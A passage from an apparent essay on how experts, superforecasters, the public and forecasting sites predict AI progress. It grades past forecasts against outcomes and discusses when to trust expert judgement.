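Researchers come closest to a consensus that machines can eventually match people. In the 2023 survey, half of those asked when HLMI would be 90% likely answered 50 years or less, and only four people in the Cybernews poll considered AGI impossible. Researchers agree less about full automation, which many respondents gave a probability near zero even by the end of the century.

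Experts also largely agree that the field tests its systems badly. In the AAAI survey, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research, and 8% disagreed. OpenAI and Epoch AI later found faults in coding benchmarks, which supports this view. Poor testing makes disagreements about the path harder to resolve, because each side can blame an inconvenient result on a bad test.

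Few researchers seem to think that progress has a single cause. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have hurt progress most, and less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have hurt it least, but they considered all five inputs important. Their estimates are rough, since suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

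Experts disagree about whether using AI to do AI research would lead to explosive progress. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was to be broadly correct that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The unchanged median doesn't establish that opinion was stable, because an evenly divided group can produce the same median as one in which everybody is unsure.

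Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Participants broadly expected agents to get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development. They disagreed about what would happen once agents could develop AI on their own, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than laboratory staff. The sample is small and the interviewers chose it, so it can't show how common each view is. But it suggests that a survey's result on this question depends on how many of its respondents work at laboratories.

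Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 44% answered "not much". Yet the middle 70% of estimates for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

The surveys are least informative about the path. AI Impacts mainly asks when machines will be able to do things, including 39 specific tasks such as folding laundry, and not which method will get them there. AAAI and Cybernews asked about methods, but respondents could interpret "current approaches" and "fundamental breakthrough" in many ways. The headline questions also group the missing abilities together, so a researcher who expects scaling to fix reliability but not continual learning has to give one answer for both.

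A better question would fix the method, the test and the date. Researchers could estimate the chance that by 2030 a system built only from transformers, pretraining, reinforcement learning and external tools will learn an unfamiliar office job as quickly as a new employee. They could then estimate the same chance for a system built by any method. The difference would show how much they think new ideas would raise the chance. Experts already forecast measurable results for particular abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 a model will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

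## What the public and skilled forecasters expect, and how past forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute also put its question about eight-hour software tasks to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years before the median expert, and the median member of the public said 2037. The superforecasters expected the fastest progress, though they usually have no special knowledge of AI.

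### Knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting

Someone can understand neural networks very well and still be bad at putting probabilities on future events. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many precise forecasts whose dates have passed, and few AI experts have made enough of them.

The Brier score is a common measure for a single yes-or-no forecast. It equals (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

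| Group | Knowledge of AI | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Mostly slight | Mostly none |
| Superforecasters | Usually not specialised | Proven, mainly on world politics and over short periods |
| Users of forecasting websites | Mixed | Varies, but the sites keep score |
| AI researchers | Deep, often in one subfield | Few have one |
| AI company leaders | Deep, and includes unreleased models | Public statements, often without probabilities |

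Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest by doing very well on a public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but it is weak evidence that superforecasters can predict when a technology will arrive if it is decades away.

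### A panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its LEAP panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for three years. It recruited 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Not everyone answers every survey, and *Wave 2* (2025), the second, drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

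For most quantities, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The ranges let the researchers separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people, and Murphy and colleagues found that each accounts for about half of the total variation. Experts also write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey.

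A question about three scenarios for the end of 2030 caused a dispute. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% would choose slow. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances of the two scenarios.

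But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", so she thinks there is no chance that most of them will. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. If he reports the average share he expects, he also answers 23%.

Critics raised this on the forum where the Forecasting Research Institute had announced the panel. According to comments under the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected the wording both there and in the report. The commenters credit the blogger titotal with a full analysis of the error. In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

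The critics had a second objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, and there is no option for less. A co-author replied that respondents who expect less can still pick "slow" as the best match. That is true, but the 28% then combines people who expect modest gains with people who expect stagnation.

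*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey that used the same kind of scenarios but asked respondents for their own probabilities. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress.

### Three groups, the same questions

The answers below are medians from several waves of the panel. The date for AI beating superforecasters comes from the fifth wave, reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The forecast of a harmful event comes from the ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

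| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | |
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030 | 75% | | 50% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

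The public usually expects slower progress than the experts do, and careless answers don't seem to be the reason. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

In the first three waves, superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of comparisons. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less. They have since raised their expectations more than the experts have. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a "technology of the decade" and 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20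 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

Profession made little difference to the experts' answers. Only 7.8% of comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would by chance alone.

The experts' date of 2050 for AGI assumes that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. A typical expert therefore gives AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%, and an even chance only by later in the 2050s. The institute's definition of AGI is also demanding, and it requires the system to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

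Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and have them scored, expect general AI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The second question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Both questions define general AI by a short list of tests, which a system could pass while still being worse than a good professional in many occupations. This difference in definition explains part of the gap of 15 years or more between Metaculus and the panel. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so people who are excited about AI may be over-represented.

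None of these groups expects an economic boom soon. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median respondent in every group predicted that the US economy would grow 2.5% a year, while official and private forecasts for the medium run are typically 2.0%. Even if AI progress is rapid, experts expected growth of about 4%. They disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

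The tenth wave, run from 16 June to 7 July 2026, supports the same conclusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid by 2030. That would be more than double the recent rate, but far below the explosive growth that some economic models allow.

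### How past forecasts turned out

Three collections grade most of the forecasts that have come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded several groups' forecasts against what happened in the previous 18 months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions.

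| Forecast | Who made it | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Experts and superforecasters | 2022 | Both groups too low |
| AI solves a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054 | AI researchers | December 2024 | Announced in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 | Panel experts | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score of 14% in 2026 | Panel experts | Late 2025 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
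| 80% time horizon of about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | Panel experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI assists with 4% of work by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | Before July 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | AI 2027 scenario | April 2025 | About $65 billion |
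| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | $30.4 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025 | 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | 80.9% |
| 2% of Americans name technology as the top national problem | 2025 survey | Winter 2024–25 | About 0.6% |
| Little effect on employment and output so far | Most forecasters | 2025 | Correct up to October 2026 |
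| AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Wrong |
| AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Dario Amodei | 2025 | Wrong |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | January 2025 | A miss, by the Ledger's verdict |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | December 2024 | Wrong |

The first row comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

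The researchers' date of 2054 is the most striking miss, although the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and a person directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The panel's version of the question was whether AI would solve a Millennium problem "or substantially assist" in solving one by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, a quarter gave it less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%. The Riemann proof seems to meet that wording even if Claude only assisted.

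A median of 2054 means that researchers gave a solution an even chance of arriving by then, so someone with that median could consistently have put 5% or 10% on a solution by 2027. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. If one of the two proofs counts, his Brier score is 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

The experts' coding forecast was too low, but the error is less dramatic than it looks because its size depends on a handful of problems. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard set contained only 15 problems. The best models had solved one each when the experts answered, and the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems in a set of that size.

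### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

He has a stake in this conclusion because he had already taken a side in the debate he was judging. In March 2025 he argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating company hype. He also belongs to the institute's panel. In his favour, he publishes his own mistakes. Two of his five formal forecasts fell outside the range he had given, and in both cases progress was much faster than he expected.

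His evidence comes mainly from mathematics and coding benchmarks, time horizons, use of AI at work and company revenue. It doesn't cover lasting memory, robots or work that is hard to check, where experts see the largest remaining gaps. His figures are therefore consistent with fast progress in mathematics and slow progress in robotics.

Todd's timing also favours his conclusion. He wrote in October 2026, before many of the forecasts came due at the end of 2026 or in 2030. The forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 was already clearly too slow. But if the experts were too optimistic in expecting driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by 2030, nobody will know for sure until then. A count made before the deadlines will therefore tend to contain too many underestimates.

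The misses aren't independent either, because a stronger model raises mathematics scores, coding scores, time horizons and revenue together. Most forecasters didn't expect the faster pace since 2024 to continue, and that one surprise could produce most of the misses. If the quantities were unrelated, the chance of five outcomes all exceeding well-calibrated median forecasts would be 1 in 32.

Some forecasters also started from outdated figures. When the panel forecast how much work AI would assist with, it saw a baseline of 2%. A later version of the underlying study replaced that figure with a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecast of 4% by the end of 2025 implied that AI use would double, but it grew by only about 40% from the corrected midpoint, to 5.7%. If these are the same measure, forecasters underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated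 its growth. The true growth is uncertain because the corrected range is so wide.

The 2025 survey avoids the timing problem because all of its questions had the same deadline, and its results are more mixed.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
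| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The high forecast, for SWE-bench Verified, may have been impossible to meet honestly, since OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark implied a ceiling of around 84%. The group underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated baseline explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that with a correct one the forecast would still have been at most about $19 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

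These forecasters were not typical. Most heard about the survey through the online following of AI Digest, which ran it, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their good forecasts of benchmark results are therefore compatible with Todd's claim that more typical forecasters underestimated the speed of progress. They also show that some people who took fast progress seriously predicted roughly how much there would be.

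These forecasters' accuracy on one year of benchmark scores doesn't show that they are also right about general AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says their accuracy would "naively" suggest that high-level machine intelligence is on track for 2030, but it also reports that forecasters who expected it after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it earlier. People disagree about general AI largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks measure, and predicting the benchmarks correctly doesn't settle that.

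### Percentage points and odds

Todd attributes part of his error to thinking in percentage points. When a benchmark is still hard, steady progress tends to multiply the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect the next gain to be small too.

A benchmark score can't keep growing by a constant factor as it nears 100%, but its odds, p/(1 − p), can, because they have no upper limit. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% at the time of the 2025 survey to 40.7% at the end of that year, so the odds grew about 34-fold. At the same rate, the score would have reached about 91% nine months later, in September 2026. Todd reports 94% for that month.

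The accuracy of this method depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% by the time the survey closed. From there, the odds only doubled during 2025, and the same calculation gives about 55% for September 2026. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have defended either number.

### Where superforecasters did better than experts

Superforecasters predicted faster progress than the experts on the time horizon questions. The two groups' median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were nearly the same, at 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3.4 for experts, but superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028 and experts in 2030. Getting from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than six months at one doubling every four months. Even at the older rate of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in early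 2027. If either trend holds, both groups' dates will be too late, though the superforecasters' will be closer.

The same is true of AI forecasting. Superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on a forecasting benchmark in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030. By July 2026, several systems had roughly matched that score. Superforecasters were less impressed by the prospect than their early date suggests. Many thought the benchmark's design favoured AI, according to Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts.

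### Forecasts that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts by 4 September 2026 and counted four as misses. The one correct forecast was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the required standard by scoring 35 points out of 42. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

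It also treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. So three company leaders could fail its test even though Todd considers such leaders only a little too optimistic. Altman's prediction is hard to grade because nobody had defined what it would mean for an agent to join the workforce.

Hinton's error was larger. He inferred from AI's progress at reading medical images that hospitals should stop training radiologists. But radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so good performance at one task was poor evidence that the job would disappear within five years.

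Forecasts of little economic change have done well, partly because companies need time to adopt a new tool and automating some of a worker's tasks can make the rest more valuable. These forecasts were also easy to get right, since national output and employment rarely move far from their trends in a year or two. There are signs of change in smaller groups. Karger and colleagues cite a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though a Danish study found that a similar fall in Denmark wasn't strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI.

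### How accurate was AI 2027?

The AI 2027 scenario is unusual because it is specific enough to check month by month. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Todd accepts the authors' own estimate that overall progress has been somewhat slower than predicted, and he considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The main evidence against his view is Naam's estimates of the length of task that agents can reliably finish inside companies.

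AI Futures Project staff also did well in the 2025 survey. Among those who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did worst compared with others on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress.

Kokotajlo also made an earlier year-by-year prediction, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of its technical claims held up, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but that most of its claims about politics and culture did not. Nardo expects this weakness to matter more because governments and public opinion increasingly affect how AI develops.

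AI 2027's most important predictions can't be checked yet. The scenario has AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, and its roughly accurate predictions about revenue and benchmarks in 2026 don't show that this will happen.

### AI systems as forecasters

Until recently, AI systems were clearly worse at forecasting than the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, asks them about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, adjusted for the difficulty of newer questions, and the institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

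Direct contests between AI systems and people show similar results. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems finished second and fifth. In a separate series, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they led by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

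These contests mostly involve events a few weeks or months away. Questions about general AI reach much further ahead and often depend on a condition, such as whether governments slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told the article's author that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

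## How to weigh expert judgement against lay forecasts

An AI researcher, a superforecaster, an AI forecasting system and a member of the public may each give a different probability for the same event. Most readers can't check the technical reasoning behind these forecasts, so they have to decide which to trust. Deferring to the people who study and build AI seems natural.

### The case for deferring to experts

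Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. AI experts know much more than other people about how AI systems work and where they fail.
2. Knowing more about a subject makes a person's forecasts about it more accurate.
3. A reader can find out who the experts are and what they expect.
4. Nobody else offers the reader a better forecast.
5. Therefore the reader should adopt the experts' forecast.

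Premise 1 is true of most experts on most technical questions. Premise 3 is weaker, because experts disagree and the wording of a survey can shift the dates they predict by decades. Most of the dispute is about premises 2 and 4.

Deferring to experts works well in medicine. A patient who rejects a diagnosis after an evening's reading is usually wrong, because the doctor has seen how thousands of earlier patients turned out. How far to defer to AI experts' forecasts depends on whether they have learned from outcomes in a similar way.

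### Does knowledge improve forecasts?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly 20 years testing forecasts by experts on politics and economics. As Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated how likely each of three possible outcomes was for every question, for instance that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

In 2005, Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Experts who strongly needed definite answers were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field.

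People often summarise Tetlock's study as showing that experts do no better than random guessing. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were hard and that the narrow answer options helped the random guesser, since nobody could lose points by predicting, say, a million per cent growth. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that a group of undergraduates did horribly. He thinks the experts should be compared with simple extrapolation, and they did poorly against that. The experts also had little incentive to try hard, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners.

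For AI, the study suggests that experts probably forecast better than the general public, and that extrapolating a trend may work as well as either. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) similarly found in case studies within AI that experts tended to be overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. But AI researchers have some advantages over political experts. They can measure how performance changes with computing power, and some see new AI systems months before the public does.

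### When experience teaches good judgement

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied how skilled people make good decisions in real settings. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that an intuitive judgement is likely to be good only if the environment is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgement exists but develops only under particular conditions.

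AI researchers meet these conditions for some questions. An engineer who guesses whether a training run will fail finds out within days and can guess again the next week. Someone who predicts benchmark scores a year ahead gets feedback once a year, on tests that keep changing. Nobody has found out whether their date for AGI was right, and AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have no series of similar events to learn from.

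Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling confident is not a reliable sign of being right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND review of methods for forecasting AGI, gives the example of a randomised trial by METR. Experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

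The lack of feedback is a strong objection to trusting experts' dates for AGI, but it applies equally to everyone else's dates, so it weakens premise 2 without refuting premise 4. Experts can also partly answer the objection by breaking a long-range forecast into earlier steps that readers can check. For example, a researcher who expects AGI in 2040 might also predict what agents will be able to do in 2028.

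### Experts and non-experts on the date of AGI

The well-known paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) seemed to show that expertise makes no difference to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 such predictions from a collection going back to the 1950s. They concluded that experts contradicted each other and that their predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as earlier predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

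*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Their data had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how each person made their prediction, and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as experts. An expert who gave a reason, such as a trend in hardware, could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

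Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the person's background. His figures appear in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

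The data are sparse, but the groups look quite different. The correction removes a reason to think expertise is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that experts forecast dates more accurately.

The RAND researchers still quoted the mistaken result in 2026, ten years after Grace's correction, as evidence about the reliability of forecasts. They had checked their citations against the original sources, but that check could not reveal the error because the original paper does contain the claim.

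### Interests, self-selection and narrow specialities

Knowledgeable people may have reasons to skew their forecasts, such as owning shares in an AI company. The RAND researchers point out that the companies investing most are often the ones predicting the earliest dates, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts.

But these interests don't all favour early dates. Yann LeCun's start-up depends on language models falling short, and an academic who has spent 20 years on a rival method may not want it to lose. Laypeople have interests too, such as an accountant's hope of keeping her job. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for outside evidence, not to assume the opposite of what the speaker claims. A forecast that would hurt the speaker if people believed it deserves some extra weight.

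Self-selection is harder to correct. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so the results of a survey of AGI researchers partly reflect who chose to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says predictions are probably biased towards early dates, both because of this self-selection and because optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

Müller and Bostrom polled groups that they had chosen in different ways, which gives an idea of how much selection matters. The table compares people who attended AGI conferences with the 100 most-cited AI authors.

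| Answer | AGI conferences | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 65% | 29% |
| Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | 2040 | 2050 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome (average) | 24% | 8% |
| Share who thought emulating a whole brain would contribute | 46% | 0% |

The groups' dates differ by only ten years, but their views of what would follow differ widely. Some of the difference in views may reflect knowledge, since people who attend AGI conferences have probably thought more about superintelligence. A reader can't separate the effects of knowledge and selection using one group's answers, but can look for conclusions shared by groups recruited in different ways.

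Experts are also specialists. A language-model researcher may know little about robot hands, and neither she nor a roboticist may know how a hospital is run. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed largely because their job involves more than reading images. Asking each specialist about the part she knows, then combining the answers, avoids much of this problem, but knowledge of any one part is little help in combining them.

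### Choosing between experts who disagree

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree. The table applies them to the dispute between LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether models like Gemini can lead to general AI.

| Evidence | What a novice can check | Difficulty in this case |
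|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | Whether each answers the other's objections | A good debater can still be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | How many take each side | They may have influenced each other |
| Recognition of their expertise | Degrees, posts and prizes | One has a Turing Award, the other a Nobel Prize |
| Interests and biases | Employers and investments | Each runs an organisation built on his own view |
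| Past record | Whether earlier predictions came true | Neither has a record on AGI |

Goldman thought experts' past records might be a novice's best evidence for judging them. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked the same way, but predicted dates for AGI can't be checked yet, so a novice who wants to judge LeCun and Hassabis by their records has to use their shorter-range predictions.

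Goldman also warned against simply counting supporters. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, the agreement of a thousand of them is no more evidence than his opinion alone. Their agreement is informative only if they would have noticed and objected had he been wrong.

### Are skilled forecasters a better choice?

Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, which most AI experts lack. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament in which most superforecasters earned their title. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters didn't fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. But the questions were generally about events a month to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting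 practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Admirers often wrongly claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review published under forum usernames, and the discussion below it show that the winning forecasts came from a much larger pool that included thousands of ordinary forecasters, and that part of their advantage came from a better way of combining answers. When forecasters and analysts each used a prediction market, they did about equally well.

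The same review found only one study comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The study was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The reviewers tentatively suggested that expertise might matter more in a complex field such as machine learning.

Premise 4 is therefore doubtful for events within a year and untested for AGI. The RAND researchers say there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh knowledge of AI against forecasting skill. They also cite a tournament on existential risks in which experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion.

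### Whom to trust on which question

The best choice depends on the question.

| Question | Group with the better claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What a method cannot yet do | Researchers who test that ability in current models | Strong for present failures, weak for lasting limits |
| Benchmark results within about a year | Forecasters who follow AI closely and start from the trend | Moderate |
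| Date of AGI | No group | Weak |
| Effects on society | Economists and people who know the affected work | Moderate for a year or two, weak beyond that |

Researchers who test current models get quick feedback, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. They also know about faulty tests and harnesses that an outsider would miss. Professionals in other fields are often better placed to judge whether a result is good enough. A lawyer can spot a useless contract without knowing how the model produced it. Neither group has shown much skill at predicting which of the models' failures will last.

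For benchmark forecasts, the mixed but fairly good results of the 2025 survey suggest giving more weight to people who know something about AI and follow trends, whatever their job title. But the survey covers only one year of unusually fast progress.

AI researchers know more about the obstacles to AGI and superforecasters know more about probabilities, but no evidence shows which matters more for predicting its date, so a reader has little reason to give either group much more than half of the weight. The RAND researchers call a signal robust if it is consistent and independent, which does not mean that it predicts dates accurately. They rate specific dates low on robustness and the general shift towards earlier dates high, because the shift appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. Even the independence of these sources is doubtful, since the forecasters read each other's work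 and react to the same new AI models.

Economists have special knowledge of how quickly firms reorganise and regulators act, which AI researchers lack. Forecasts of little economic change have also held up so far. If AI becomes much more capable, though, past data on slow adoption may no longer apply, and a good forecast of AI's effects would then need both economists and AI researchers.

### Scoring a forecaster

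A reader can compare forecasters by their average Brier score over many questions. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a lower average is better.

A forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 0.25, and at 100% it is 0.30.

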